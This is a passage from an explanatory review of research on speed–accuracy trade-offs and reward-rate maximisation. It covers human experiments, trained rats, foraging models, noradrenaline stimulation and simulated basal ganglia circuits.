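A version with faster cues tested whether people still have time for this adjustment when they decide quickly. Patterns appeared every 50 milliseconds, and average decision times fell to between 0.3 and 0.4 seconds in easy games and about 0.4 seconds in mixed ones. Thresholds still fell more steeply in the mixed games, though the difference was less reliable. This weakens the argument that people facing a deadline keep a constant threshold simply because perceptual decisions are short.

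The delay after a correct answer also mattered, although it does not affect the best threshold. Making it as long as the delay after an error flattened the reward-rate curve. With the faster cues, the difference between easy and mixed games was then no longer reliable. People seem to adjust their threshold more when setting it wrongly would greatly reduce their reward rate.

The sixth experiment reversed the prediction by making easy cues right 90% of the time and hard ones 60%, a mixture for which the best threshold rises slightly during a trial. Participants' thresholds stayed roughly flat instead of rising, whereas they fell in games containing only hard trials. The change was again in the predicted direction but incomplete.

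Malhotra and colleagues suggest that people favour falling thresholds because erring in that direction loses less reward. In the easy games, a threshold that rises during a trial reduces reward much more than one that falls at the same rate. A person who is unsure of the best slope can therefore limit the likely loss by letting the threshold fall a little. This resembles the earlier argument for setting a constant threshold slightly too high.

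### When looking is a waste of time

In the difficult games of the first Pacman experiment, the best policy was to answer immediately, because the arrow cues were right only half the time. The experimenters told participants this, and a picture of an animal identified the type of game. Participants still watched for about a second, or around five useless arrows, before answering. Delays after a guess averaged 6.5 seconds, so that second reduced their earnings by about 13%.

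*Learning to Allocate Limited Time to Decisions with Different Expected Outcomes* (Khodadadi, Fakhari and Busemeyer, 2018) describes an experiment that made the time lost by looking longer even clearer. Participants watched a canoe move left or right in half-second steps and predicted which of two flags it would reach. On easy trials, 65% of the steps went toward the correct flag, and a correct answer won 20 coins. On hard trials, the figures were 51% and one coin. Errors lost the same amounts, and on easy trials they also brought a three-second timeout. A coloured face showed which kind of trial was coming, and each block lasted one minute.

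On a hard trial, the canoe would need a lead of 28 steps before the odds of being right reached three to one, which would take almost six minutes on average. The best policy is to guess at once and move on to the next trial, which may be easy.

Of the 26 people in the analysis, 14 had clearly adopted this policy by the last five of their 40 blocks. Thresholds on hard trials fell with practice on average, so some of the other 12 may have needed more time.

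Slow learners would have had trouble seeing the benefit of guessing on hard trials, because each hard trial changed their total by only one coin and the reward for guessing came later, in extra easy trials. A person who judged each decision by its own result would see little reason to answer faster. Khodadadi and colleagues compared ten models of how people adjusted their thresholds. A reinforcement-learning model that subtracts the opportunity cost of time fit most participants best, but on a stricter measure of fit, two models with no explicit penalty for time described some people better.

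On the easy trials, 21 of the 26 participants were not cautious enough at the start, with thresholds below the best one. In the last five blocks, eight were still reliably below it, seven were above it, and 11 showed no clear difference. The best threshold on these trials was quite high because each error lost participants 20 coins and three seconds, so an ordinary level of caution could easily be too little.

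Their second experiment, with 20 people in the analysis, removed the coloured faces and made the easy trials easier. The best policy was now a single threshold that fell during each trial. Most people seemed to decide first whether the trial was easy or hard, then use a different threshold for each type. In the pigeon task, by contrast, people used the same threshold for weak and strong evidence when their decisions took equally long.

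The difference may come partly from pace, since decisions about the canoe took several seconds. It may also depend on which models were compared, because people using a single falling threshold would also answer at shorter distances on hard trials. The extra step of judging difficulty sacrificed little reward, since the best version of that strategy could earn about 97% as much as the best falling threshold.

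### Changes in the middle of a decision

In the third version of the pigeon task, the evidence became stronger or weaker at a known moment. A timer on the screen counted down to the change, which came at about the person's typical response time from an earlier block. The same person should usually have a higher threshold after the evidence becomes strong than after it becomes weak.

Participants' thresholds differed in that direction. In control blocks where the evidence strength stayed the same throughout, late decisions did not differ reliably between weak and strong evidence, so the result seems to come from the change in strength. People started with about the same threshold whether or not a change was coming, so they adjusted it during the trial rather than in advance.

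Another analysis compared each person's change in threshold with the direction and size of the possible gain in reward. The rank correlations were modest, at 0.34 when the evidence improved and 0.26 when it got worse. These may overstate how well people adjusted, because random measurement error can produce some positive correlation. If chance made someone's initial threshold look too low, their later threshold would tend to look higher, and the theory would also predict that a rise increases reward.

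The threshold is also harder to measure after the evidence changes strength, because the pigeon's position on the screen is no longer enough to determine how much evidence the person has. When the evidence is twice as strong, each unit of movement provides twice as much information about the correct pile. Suppose the pigeon is at 0.3 after a change from weak to strong evidence. If it covered 0.2 of that distance before the change, the odds of being right are about 25 to 1. If it covered only 0.1 before the change, they are about 55 to 1. A threshold that looks constant in distance could therefore still vary in the amount of evidence it represents.

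### Vision and self-motion

People can also change thresholds between trials that arrive in random order, if they can recognise the type of trial straight away. In *Tuning the speed-accuracy trade-off to maximize reward rate in multisensory decision-making* (2015), Drugowitsch, DeAngelis and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which seven people judged whether they were moving slightly left or right of straight ahead. On some trials they saw a moving pattern that suggested self-motion, on others they physically moved without seeing the pattern, and on the rest they had both.

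Adding physical movement to the visual display gives the person more evidence per second. If the threshold stayed the same, answers should become faster, more accurate or both, but not less accurate. But when the visual motion was clear, people made more errors with both kinds of information than with vision alone, so they must have lowered their thresholds on the combined trials. Those trials had the highest reward rates because the answers were faster.

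The experimenters did not pay participants for correct answers, so the analysis assumed that participants valued each one equally. Under that assumption, they achieved a median of about 94% of the best reward rate. Guessing immediately would have lowered the reward rate by 25–30%, so looking first helped considerably, but participants could have obtained most of their reward without it.

Unlike the participants in most other studies, these people set their thresholds too low. A likely reason is that trials were about six seconds apart, so answering carefully added relatively little to the total time. In some conditions the best policy was to watch until the two-second display ended. The hypothetical person in the earlier comparison of delays, whose normalised threshold always stays at 0.82 seconds, would be 32% too low with a six-second wait, but this would reduce their earnings by less than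 3%.

Drugowitsch and colleagues favour incomplete learning as the explanation. Participants received feedback only during early training, and their thresholds were furthest from the best ones where reward rate changed least with the threshold. Someone who adjusts their threshold by following improvements in reward would learn slowly in those conditions. This pattern is hard to explain as protection against an unsteady threshold, because that should make people too cautious, and these participants were too hasty.

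## Experiments with animals

Laboratory animals usually work under conditions that help them find the best reward rate or that make caution more worthwhile. A thirsty rat earning drops of water has more at stake than a student earning course credit. The rat's sessions usually last a set time, which favours quick answers, at least until it has drunk enough. Animals often complete thousands of trials before researchers judge their performance.

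Rats often face long waits after errors, so a level of caution that was excessive in some human experiments can look optimal in a rat. For the faint dots in the earlier examples, the best error rate is 36% when the total delay is about 0.7 seconds, as in Starns and Ratcliff's 2012 experiment. It falls to 15% when the delay is 3.3 seconds, which is typical of the rat experiment described next.

### How close trained rats come to the best policy

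In *Strategically managing learning during perceptual decision making* (2023), Masís, Chapman and colleagues trained 26 rats to tell two objects apart. A rat licked a central port to make one of the objects appear on a screen, then licked a port on the left or right to identify it. The objects appeared in various sizes and rotations. Correct answers earned water, and the rats worked for about two hours a day.

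After training, the rats clustered around the optimal performance curve. About 15 of the 26 earned more than 99% of the maximum reward rate possible at their individual signal-to-noise ratios.

The long waits in this task make it fairly easy to come close to the maximum reward rate. Every reward came with an unavoidable wait of 6.4 seconds, so a poorly chosen decision time added little to the total. For example, a rat with a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.67 per second maximises its reward rate with an average decision time of about 0.6 seconds and an error rate of 20%. Any average decision time between 0.35 and 1 second would still earn it at least 99% of the maximum, and guessing immediately would earn 83%.

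The best decision time also hardly depends on skill in this range, staying between 0.57 and 0.63 seconds for error rates from 10% to 25%. A rat that always took 0.6 seconds would therefore lie near the curve without adjusting to anything. Masís and colleagues acknowledge that their rats covered only part of the curve and might not do as well with other delays. A 2013 experiment by Reinagel, which they cite, provides stronger evidence that rats adjust. Rats in that experiment took longer to decide when the timeouts after errors were longer.

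These calculations leave out any extra time the rats took before starting a new trial, on the assumption that a pausing rat has temporarily left the task. Counting typical pauses would lower the scores, but the average would stay above 90% of the maximum.

### Slow answers early in training

The rats were much further from the best reward rate when they started. They answered slowly at first and sped up as they became more accurate. One rat initially gave up more than 20% of its available reward rate, and the group average followed the same pattern.

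An animal that cannot yet tell the objects apart would get the most water per minute by guessing immediately. A rat that is right half the time and gets 20% less water per minute than it would by guessing instantly is spending about 1.2 seconds on each decision. About four percentage points of that loss were unavoidable because the rats had to wait at least 0.35 seconds before answering.

Balci's human participants also started slowly, which the researchers described as a preference for accuracy. Masís and colleagues propose that slow answers can be an investment. Looking for longer lowers a rat's current reward rate but may raise later ones by helping the rat learn what distinguishes the objects.

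To study this trade-off, they built a drift diffusion model that learns. The model multiplies the incoming evidence by a weight u before adding it up. A larger weight amplifies both the signal and the noise that arrives with it, but not the noise inside the accumulator. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore rises towards a limit:

ã = ã_max / (1 + k/u²)

Here ã_max is the highest ratio the animal could reach with practice, and k compares the variance of the internal noise with that of the incoming noise. After an error, the model changes the weight by an amount that depends on the evidence it received in that trial. Longer viewing provides more evidence, so the correction is larger on average.

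While the error rate is still close to 50%, the model gives simple expressions for the speed of learning and the reward rate:

learning speed ∝ DT / (DT + Davg)

RR = 0.5 / (DT + Davg)

Davg is the average delay per trial, excluding the decision time DT. It was about 4.9 seconds for these rats at the start. Increasing DT speeds up learning but lowers the reward rate.

| Decision time | Learning speed, compared with 0.25 s | Rewards per minute |
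|---|---|---|
| 0.25 s | 1 | 5.8 |
| 0.5 s | 1.9 | 5.5 |
| 1 s | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| 2 s | 6.0 | 4.3 |

A rat that looks for 1 second instead of a quarter of a second learns 3.5 times as fast but gives up 13% of its current rewards. Long waits between trials make this trade-off worthwhile, because the extra looking adds relatively little to the length of a trial. The wait after a correct answer also affects the trade-off, although it doesn't affect the best threshold for an animal that has finished learning.

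### The best policy over the whole of training

Whether an animal benefits from answering slowly depends on how long it will keep doing the task. On the first day of training, slow answers that help a rat learn may improve its performance for weeks. By the last day, it has little to gain from learning and should maximise its current reward rate.

In simulations, a model that always maximised its current reward rate began by guessing. It learned so little from these guesses that it stayed inaccurate for a long time. Two other models earned less at first but soon overtook it. One kept a constant, moderately high threshold, and the other started with a high threshold and gradually moved it towards the threshold that maximised current reward rate.

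The policy with the highest total reward started with extremely slow decisions. To follow it, a rat would have to know in advance how long training would last and how good it could become. But the two simpler policies earned about 99% as much, so an animal could get most of the benefit without knowing either.

The rats' early decisions were slower than the guessing model's and faster than the ideal policy's. In fits of the drift diffusion model, the rats' thresholds fell during training while their drift rates rose. A high starting threshold that gradually falls matches this pattern better than a constant threshold does.

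### Testing whether longer looks speed up learning

The researchers next controlled how long trained rats looked at a new pair of objects. Compared with their own previous averages, seven rats had to take longer before answering and five had to answer sooner. Both groups began with accuracy below 50%, because the researchers had deliberately paired each object with the side the rats did not expect.

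From the second session onwards, the slow group was significantly more accurate. Because looking longer improves accuracy even without any new learning, Masís and colleagues compared learning by estimating each rat's signal-to-noise ratio from its error rates and decision times. This ratio rose faster in the slow group. The slow rats got water at a lower rate at first, overtook the others about halfway through, and tended to have received more in total by the end.

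These results exclude three other rats assigned to answer quickly, two because they completed too few practice trials and one because it failed to learn. Excluding the rat that failed to learn makes the groups look more alike, so that exclusion cannot explain the difference between them. A bigger limitation is that the estimated ratios depend on the drift diffusion model. Testing both groups with the same response deadline after training would avoid this, but the researchers note that experimenters cannot quickly teach a rat a new deadline.

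### Objects the rats could not see

If rats slow down to learn, they should not slow down when there is nothing to learn. Sixteen trained rats saw a new pair of visible objects, while eight saw the familiar pair made completely or almost completely transparent, so that they could not do better than chance.

The rats with new visible objects slowed down significantly for the first six sessions and returned to their usual speed by the end of the thirteenth. The rats with invisible objects slowed down only in the first half of their first session. They then became faster than they had been with visible objects, which moved them closer to the best policy for their task, guessing at once.

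The researchers had removed the minimum response time for the transparent objects, which alone might have sped the rats up. They therefore removed it for the visible objects too, and the response times still differed.

Slowing down after errors does not explain the results either. Throughout training, rats took about 50 milliseconds longer to respond after an error, yet those shown transparent objects sped up while still making errors on half the trials. Their speeding up is also hard to reconcile with the simple rule of Simen and colleagues, in which the threshold rises when the reward rate falls, because making the objects transparent lowered the reward rate.

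Masís and colleagues also found that rats that slowed down most for new visible objects learned fastest and later earned the most reward. Differences in slowing accounted for 38% of the variation in early learning speed. The rats chose their own speed, so something else, such as greater attention to the objects, might have made some of them both slower and better at learning.

The experiment shows that rats respond to more than their error rate, but it does not fully establish that they judge how much they can learn. Transparent objects also give a rat nothing to inspect, and a rat might look longer at a visible object just because it is new. A stricter test would use new, visible objects that provide no information about which side is correct. The learning model starts every new task with a high threshold and cannot estimate how much can be learned from it.

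Some early slowness probably comes instead from the unfamiliar demands of choosing. In *Learning to Choose* (2024), rats learned the reward value of visual stimuli before they had to choose between them. They were still slower when they began making choices, and their fitted thresholds fell after a single session of choice practice. The rats in the experiments with new objects, by contrast, already knew how the task worked.

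The same reasoning may apply to people. Masís and colleagues suggest that participants who decide too slowly may still be learning or believe they have more to learn. Balci's participants fit this account, because their drift rates rose as their thresholds fell. The account is less convincing for volunteers who know they will do only one short session, unless they carry over a habit that suits longer tasks. Researchers could test the idea by changing how many sessions participants expect. People who look longer to learn should speed up when they know that few trials remain.

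### Why monkeys and people seem to differ

*Of monkeys and men* reviews the idea that monkeys and people lower their thresholds during a decision. Doing so can raise reward rate when difficulty varies. The review draws on a comparison of constant and falling thresholds across experiments from several laboratories, and the results did not divide neatly by species. In four illustrative data sets, falling thresholds fitted better in one from monkeys and one from people, while constant thresholds were adequate in the other two.

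Falling thresholds were more common after extensive practice and in tasks that delayed the reward for a quick correct answer. As in the monkey experiments described earlier, such a delay gives the decision-maker a reason to keep looking until the delay ends. Fitting a smooth curve to this behaviour could produce a threshold that starts high and falls, even if every trial is equally hard.

Monkeys usually train for much longer than people, which makes it hard to separate the effects of practice from differences between species. In *When humans behave like monkeys*, practice and delayed feedback made people's fast decisions more efficient, so at least part of the apparent difference between species may come from how researchers train and reward their subjects. This result does not show that monkeys and people would use the same thresholds under identical conditions.

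A falling threshold is also not enough to show that monkeys are maximising reward rate. According to the review, most studies offering this explanation did not vary the rewards. In the human experiment by Drugowitsch and colleagues in 2012, payment did not depend on performance. Monkeys might lower their thresholds to earn more, because looking becomes tiring, or because they have learned a fixed routine.

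Rats also differ from people and monkeys in how their accuracy changes with response time. Shevinsky and Reinagel (2019), in *The Interaction Between Elapsed Time and Decision Accuracy*, gave people and rats the same motion task. People's slower answers were less accurate, as researchers have often found in people and monkeys, but rats' slower answers were more accurate. A falling decision threshold would make slower answers less accurate, so these rats show no sign of one.

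The pure drift diffusion model, in which quick and slow answers are equally accurate, doesn't predict the rats' pattern either. One possible explanation is that the starting point varies between trials, which produces quick errors when the evidence begins close to the wrong threshold. This variation also makes the best decision time longer, so a rat whose performance lies exactly on the pure model's curve may be a little too fast.

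### Odours and flowers

Some papers on human decisions cite experiments with rodents and bumblebees as evidence that animals can find the best reward rate. These experiments are relevant to the speed–accuracy trade-off, but they did not compare the animals' reward rates with the highest possible rates.

In 2003 Uchida and Mainen trained rats to distinguish odours, including difficult mixtures of two. The rats reached their maximum accuracy after a single sniff lasting less than 200 milliseconds. If further sniffing adds nothing, stopping early maximises both accuracy and reward rate. The rats' speed therefore cannot show which of the two they were pursuing.

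In 2006, Rinberg and colleagues found a trade-off between speed and accuracy in mice. They controlled how long the mice smelled each odour and found that accuracy improved with longer sampling, but more slowly when the odours were harder to tell apart. This shows that mice can benefit from extra evidence. But because the experimenters chose the sampling time, they could not test whether mice would stop sampling at the point that maximises reward rate.

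In a 2003 experiment by Chittka and colleagues, bumblebees chose their own speed as they looked for rewarding artificial flowers of a particular colour. Some bees were consistently quick and inaccurate, while others were slow and accurate. When a wrong flower brought a penalty instead of no reward, each bee slowed down and made fewer mistakes.

Penalties for errors raise the threshold that maximises reward rate, so bees maximising reward rate should slow down, as these bees did. The size of the change is harder to interpret because the researchers did not calculate the best speed for each bee. A bee that only tries to avoid unpleasant flowers would also slow down. The lasting differences between individuals resemble the preferred levels of caution that seem to explain some human results.

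### When foraging animals are too impatient

Foraging animals must also decide which opportunities are worth their time. *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making* (Sutlief, Walters and colleagues, 2025) analyses two such decisions. In the first, an animal meets a single opportunity, such as prey, and either takes it or moves on. In the second, it chooses between a small reward soon and a larger one later.

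Earlier experiments suggest that animals come close to the highest reward rate when they accept or reject a single opportunity. But when they choose between two rewards, they take the smaller, sooner one too often. General impatience would not explain why they do well at the first kind of decision.

Let r be the reward from a pursuit and t the time it takes. Let t_out be the average time spent on everything else between one such pursuit and the next, and ρ_out the reward rate during that time. Sutlief and colleagues show that the value of starting the pursuit, expressed as an equivalent immediate reward, is

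value = (r − ρ_out·t) · t_out / (t_out + t)

The first bracket subtracts what the animal would have earned elsewhere in the same time. The fraction reduces the result further, because a longer pursuit takes up a larger share of the animal's time.

When an animal meets a single opportunity, only the first bracket determines whether its value is positive. The animal should accept if r/t is greater than ρ_out, regardless of how long it spends on other activities. But t_out can change which of two rewards is better. Suppose an animal can take 2 units after 2 seconds or 4 units after 8 seconds, then has to wait 10 seconds without reward before choosing again. The small reward yields 10 units a minute and the large one 13.3, so the animal should wait for the large one.

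An animal that treated the 10-second wait as if it lasted only 2 seconds would wrongly choose the small reward, because it would estimate that the small reward yields 30 units a minute and the large one only 24. It would make this error whenever it treated the wait as shorter than 4 seconds. The same mistake would not affect its decision about a single opportunity, provided that it still judged the reward rates correctly.

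Under Sutlief and colleagues' malapportionment hypothesis, animals and people judge reward rates well but give too little weight to the time spent outside the current pursuit. They compared several possible errors and found that this kind reproduces both good decisions about single opportunities and impatient choices between two. It also fits earlier findings that animals underestimate the delay after a reward. However, the study is purely theoretical, and matching these broad patterns does not directly test how animals represent time.

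### Apparent mistakes that can maximise reward rate

Some familiar signs of irrational impatience can come from maximising reward rate. One is hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward falls quickly over the first few seconds of delay and more slowly after that. Economists often treat exponential discounting as the rational alternative because it keeps preferences consistent over time. But if an animal earns nothing outside the current pursuit, the formula becomes

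value = r / (1 + t/t_out)

which is hyperbolic. With 10 seconds between pursuits, a reward of 4 units is worth 2 after a 10-second delay and 1 after a 30-second delay. The steepness depends on the time between pursuits, so a difference in discounting between two experiments may come from their timing and not from the animals' patience.

A reward-rate maximiser can also reverse its preference when both rewards are delayed further. If the wait before the next choice in the earlier example is only 2 seconds, the small reward is better, at 30 units a minute compared with 24 for the large one. Adding 10 seconds to both delays reduces these rates to about 8.6 and 12, so the animal should now choose the large reward. Psychologists call this switch the delay effect and have often treated it as an error.

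Two other apparent anomalies can arise when the animal earns rewards outside the current pursuit. In the magnitude effect, large rewards seem to lose a smaller proportion of their value with delay than small ones do. This is consistent with maximising reward rate, because the rewards missed during a given delay are a smaller fraction of a large reward. In the sign effect, gains seem to lose importance with delay faster than losses do. A reward-rate maximiser would show this effect too, because rewards missed during the delay reduce the value of a gain but add to the harm of a loss.

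Differences between people and other animals may also be partly due to the task. In many studies, people state preferences about delayed rewards without waiting for them, and can carry on with other activities in the meantime. Animals usually have to wait and cannot earn anything else while they do. Animals therefore give up more by waiting, so they should discount delayed rewards more steeply even if they weigh time in the same way as people.

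The remaining error, choosing the smaller reward when waiting would earn more, does not explain why people look too long at moving dots. Someone who gave too little weight to the pauses between trials would set the threshold too low and decide too soon.

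## Brain circuits that move the threshold

In the experiments described so far, researchers inferred the threshold from behaviour. Neuroscientists can also move it directly by stimulating particular neurons. This can show that those neurons affect the threshold, but not what the animal's goal is, because the experimenter is setting the threshold. Neuroscientists can also simulate a brain circuit and watch how its threshold changes as it learns. A simulation can show that a plausible learning mechanism would raise the reward rate, but not that real brains use it.

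### Stimulating noradrenaline neurons in rats

The locus coeruleus is a small cluster of brainstem neurons that supplies most of the brain's noradrenaline, a chemical involved in arousal and attention. Earlier evidence that it affects the threshold came from human pupil size, which also reflects activity elsewhere in the brain, and from drugs that act on several brain systems. Xia, Maheu and colleagues (2026), in *Regulation of the decision threshold by the locus coeruleus*, stimulated locus coeruleus neurons in rats.

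A rat started each trial by poking its nose into a central port. Lights on the left and right then produced ten flashes a second between them, each with a 75% chance of coming from the correct side. The rat could answer at any time by poking the port on one side, and a correct answer earned sugar water. The wait before the next trial was 5 seconds after a correct answer and 8 seconds after an error. Without any treatment, 32 rats completed about 515,000 trials, averaging 75.8% correct with a typical response time of 0.95 seconds.

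Xia and colleagues injected nine rats with a virus that makes noradrenaline neurons produce an artificial receptor. The drug DCZ activates that receptor and makes the neurons fire more. Each rat received salt water on some days and one of two doses of DCZ on others, so the researchers could compare each animal with itself. The rats answered more slowly and more accurately on DCZ days, especially at the higher dose. In fits of the drift diffusion model, their thresholds rose while their drift rates hardly changed.

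Together, these changes rule out some other explanations. A lower drift rate would have made the rats less accurate, and slower movements would not have made them more accurate. General sluggishness is also unlikely, because the rats started new trials sooner on DCZ, after both correct answers and errors. To test whether the rats were paying more attention, the researchers estimated the share of trials they answered without using the flashes, which stayed at around 5%.

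Less noise in the evidence could also make decisions slower and more accurate, because fewer would end early by chance. Jahn and colleagues (2018) found in *Dual contributions of noradrenaline to behavioural flexibility and motivation* that clonidine, a drug that acts on the noradrenaline system, made monkeys' choices slower and more consistent. But the monkeys had to wait before responding, so the researchers could not use decision times to distinguish less noise from a higher threshold.

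The rat experiment can separate these explanations better. The fits hold the noise constant, so a real drop in noise would appear as equal percentage rises in drift rate and threshold. Xia and colleagues found a reliable rise only in the threshold, although a small change in drift rate would be hard to detect in nine rats.

Five other rats received a virus without the artificial receptor. The lower dose of DCZ had no effect on them, but the higher dose made them slightly slower and more accurate, so the drug itself probably caused part of the high-dose effect. The comparison is also imperfect because the two groups received different types of virus. Brain tissue provided a further check that DCZ had activated the neurons, but the published statistics for it are inconsistent because a t value of 1.155 with 10 degrees of freedom does not give the stated p value of 0.035.

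### Giving rats clonidine

Xia and colleagues gave six more rats clonidine, which activates α2 receptors, one of several receptor types through which noradrenaline acts. The drug made the rats slower and more accurate and raised their fitted thresholds. Accuracy improved most at 20 micrograms per kilogram of body weight. At 50 micrograms, the rats were slow but no more accurate, and they completed fewer trials, probably because they were sedated.

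These results suggest that noradrenaline raises the threshold through α2 receptors, but clonidine does not simply imitate stimulation of the locus coeruleus. Neurons there also have α2 receptors, which reduce the neurons' firing when activated, so clonidine can lower the supply of noradrenaline while activating α2 receptors elsewhere in the brain. This may explain why clonidine made rats slower to start trials, whereas stimulating the locus coeruleus made them faster. Clonidine also acts on imidazoline receptors, which are not part of the noradrenaline system. Xia and colleagues propose testing whether drugs that block α2 receptors lower the threshold.

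### Whether the slower rats earned more

Xia and colleagues graph the treated rats' speed and accuracy but don't give the averages as numbers. The delays and the untreated averages imply that a rat's reward rate would stay the same if each additional percentage point of accuracy took about 0.12 extra seconds, and would rise if it took less.

The pure drift diffusion model predicts such a rise. Suppose perception and movement take 0.4 seconds and the threshold increases by 20% from its untreated average. Accuracy would rise from 75.8% to 79.7%, and response time from 0.95 to 1.16 seconds. Each extra percentage point of accuracy would add only about 0.05 seconds, and the reward rate would rise from about 6.8 to 7.1 rewards a minute, not counting the time taken to start trials. In this example, the threshold that maximises reward rate gives about 89% accuracy, so the untreated rats would have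 been deciding too quickly.

Waiting for more flashes may have helped the rats less than the model predicts. A rat that just followed the first one-sided flash would be right 75% of the time, almost as often as the untreated rats were, so the untreated rats seem to have made poor use of the later flashes.

The reward rate also depends on the time taken to start each trial. Stimulation shortened this time and clonidine lengthened it, so the same rise in threshold could come with a higher reward rate under stimulation and a lower one under clonidine. Increasing the clonidine dose from 20 to 50 micrograms must have lowered the reward rate, because the rats took longer over each trial without becoming more accurate.

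A measured increase in reward rate after stimulation would show that the untreated rats had been too hasty, but not that the locus coeruleus normally adjusts the threshold to increase reward. To test that, researchers could lengthen the wait after errors and check whether activity in the locus coeruleus changes with the threshold, and whether blocking that activity stops the rats from adjusting.

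### How a simulated circuit sets its threshold

*A plastic corticostriatal circuit model of adaptation in perceptual decision making* (2013) simulates a brain circuit for judging which way dots are moving. Two groups of neurons in the cortex gather evidence, one for left and one for right. When one group becomes active enough, it excites the caudate nucleus, part of the deep brain structures called the basal ganglia. This releases the superior colliculus, which controls eye movements, from constant inhibition. A burst of activity there moves the eyes to one side and completes the decision.

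The strength of the connections from cortex to caudate sets the threshold. The stronger they are, the less activity in the cortex it takes to trigger a decision, so less evidence has to accumulate first. Xia and colleagues suggest that noradrenaline might raise the threshold at a later stage, by making the superior colliculus harder to activate.

In the simulation, a reward raises dopamine, which strengthens these connections and lowers the threshold. A missing reward does the opposite. Between these events, dopamine stays slightly below the level needed to keep the connections stable, so they gradually weaken. Longer pauses therefore raise the threshold, as maximising reward rate requires. When the researchers added 0.3 seconds to both the normal wait and the error timeout, the threshold rose slightly further than it should have.

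The circuit also adapted its threshold to difficulty. The threshold took about 30 trials to settle at a higher level after a switch from easy to hard blocks, and about 60 to settle at a lower level after the reverse switch. For a motion strength that appeared in both kinds of block, the circuit's decisions were slower and more accurate in the hard blocks. Experimenters could look for this difference in people or animals.

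In these simulations, the researchers selected the dopamine settings that gave the highest reward rate, then tested how the circuit performed when the task changed. They assumed that a brain could learn these settings, so the simulations do not explain how it would do so.

### Objective and subjective reward rate

Other dopamine settings led to thresholds that were too high or too low to maximise reward rate. To find out whether these thresholds suited a preference for speed or accuracy, the researchers compared them with those that maximise the subjective reward rate mentioned earlier. With RT for the mean response time, its formula is

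Rs = (1 − ka·ER) / (D + ks·(RT + ER·Dp))

The weights ka and ks lie between 0 and 1 and represent how much the chooser cares about accuracy and speed. If both are 1, the formula gives the objective reward rate. Lowering ka has the same effect as giving the chooser part of a reward for each error, so the best threshold falls.

Lowering ks raises the best threshold, because time spent on a trial matters less. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by ks shows that the chooser should act as if the normal wait were D/ks. Someone with ks = 0.5 therefore has the same best threshold as an objective reward-rate maximiser who mistakes a half-second wait for a full second.

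For example, suppose the dots are faint (ã = 1 per second), the wait is half a second, the error timeout is 1.5 seconds, and perception and movement take a quarter of a second. The best error rate is about 20% under the objective reward rate. It falls to 17% if ks is 0.5 and rises to 26% if ka is 0.5.

In the simulated circuit, stronger dopamine responses to rewards and missing rewards produced thresholds that suited a preference for speed. Lower baseline dopamine, or a weaker response to the dots, produced thresholds that suited a preference for accuracy. But the circuit does not use the two weights in the subjective reward rate, which the researchers chose afterwards to match its thresholds in the easy and hard conditions. With two adjustable weights and only two thresholds to match, a good fit is weak evidence that the circuit maximises this rate.

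### The direction of learning

In *How cortico-basal ganglia-thalamic subnetworks can shift decision policies to increase reward rate*, Bahuguna, Verstynen and Rubin (2025) examined whether dopamine-driven learning moves a circuit towards a higher reward rate. They simulated 300 circuits linking the cortex, the basal ganglia and the thalamus, a relay structure whose activity triggered the choice. The circuits had different connection strengths, and some were naturally faster than others.

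Each circuit chose between two options, one that was always rewarded and one that never was. The incoming evidence was equally strong for both, so the circuit could find the better option only through rewards. "Accuracy" here means choosing the rewarded option, not identifying a noisy stimulus. Dopamine represented the difference between actual and expected reward and changed the connections from the cortex to the striatum, the part of the basal ganglia that includes the caudate nucleus. After 15 trials, the circuits chose correctly about 90% of the time.

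Bahuguna and colleagues paused learning after 2, 4, 6 and 15 trials. At each pause they ran 300 test trials and fitted a drift rate and a threshold, so each circuit traced a path across a map with drift rate on one axis and threshold on the other. For any point on the map, they could calculate the direction in which speed, accuracy or reward rate would improve fastest. They then measured how closely the circuit's next step matched each direction.

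The steps most closely matched the direction for increasing reward rate. Drift rates rose in all three speed groups, while thresholds fell in the slow circuits and rose slightly in the fast ones. Two unrewarded trials in a row raised the threshold and slowed the next decisions, whereas two rewarded trials lowered the threshold. One rewarded and one unrewarded trial improved the reward rate more than two rewarded trials did, because the circuit strengthened the good option and weakened the bad one.

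With 300 simulated circuits, even a modest difference can be highly significant, so its size matters more than its significance. The average advantage of reward rate over accuracy was about 0.48 standard deviations of the differences between circuits. If those differences followed a bell curve, roughly a third of the circuits would have matched accuracy better than reward rate. Bahuguna and colleagues also ran 150 circuits with less reliable rewards, and their test statistics give the following advantages.

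| How often the better option paid | Advantage of reward rate over accuracy, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 |
| 95% | 0.68 |
| 90% | 0.33 |
| 75% | 0.08 |

At 75%, the difference was no longer statistically reliable. Unrewarded trials raised thresholds and slowed decisions, so learning sped up decisions less. The simulation covers only the first few trials, and longer training might give a different result when rewards are unreliable.

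### What the match depends on

The circuits could change in the direction that increases reward rate, even though their learning rule responds only to rewards and not to their rate, because stronger connections for the better option make decisions faster as well as more accurate. Bahuguna and colleagues see this as a strength of the circuit's design, since speed improves without a separate reward for it. They acknowledge that the circuits did not maximise their current reward rate, which would have required guessing immediately until the circuits had learned to distinguish the options.

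The match also depends on how the researchers defined reward rate. They divided accuracy by response time, with no wait between trials. In a drift diffusion model of a circuit with drift rate, threshold and noise all set to 1, and a quarter of a second for perception and movement, accuracy improves fastest if the drift rate and threshold rise equally. With no wait, reward rate improves fastest if the drift rate rises and the threshold falls. With a 5-second wait, as in the rat experiment, the drift rate should still rise but the threshold should hardly change. With even longer waits, the best combination of changes for reward rate approaches the one for accuracy.

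These directions also depend on the units of measurement. Drift rate and threshold are different kinds of quantity, so there is no natural way to equate a change in one with a change in the other. Switching from seconds to milliseconds, with the noise still set to 1, would stretch one axis of the map and shrink the other, and could change which goal the circuits' steps match best.

Varying the pause between trials would be a stronger test. In the 2013 circuit, longer pauses weaken the connections to the caudate and raise the threshold. Bahuguna and colleagues' learning rule has no separate term for the pause, so their circuits would probably learn much the same way whether the next trial came immediately or 5 seconds later. The best threshold, however, would be much higher with the longer pause.
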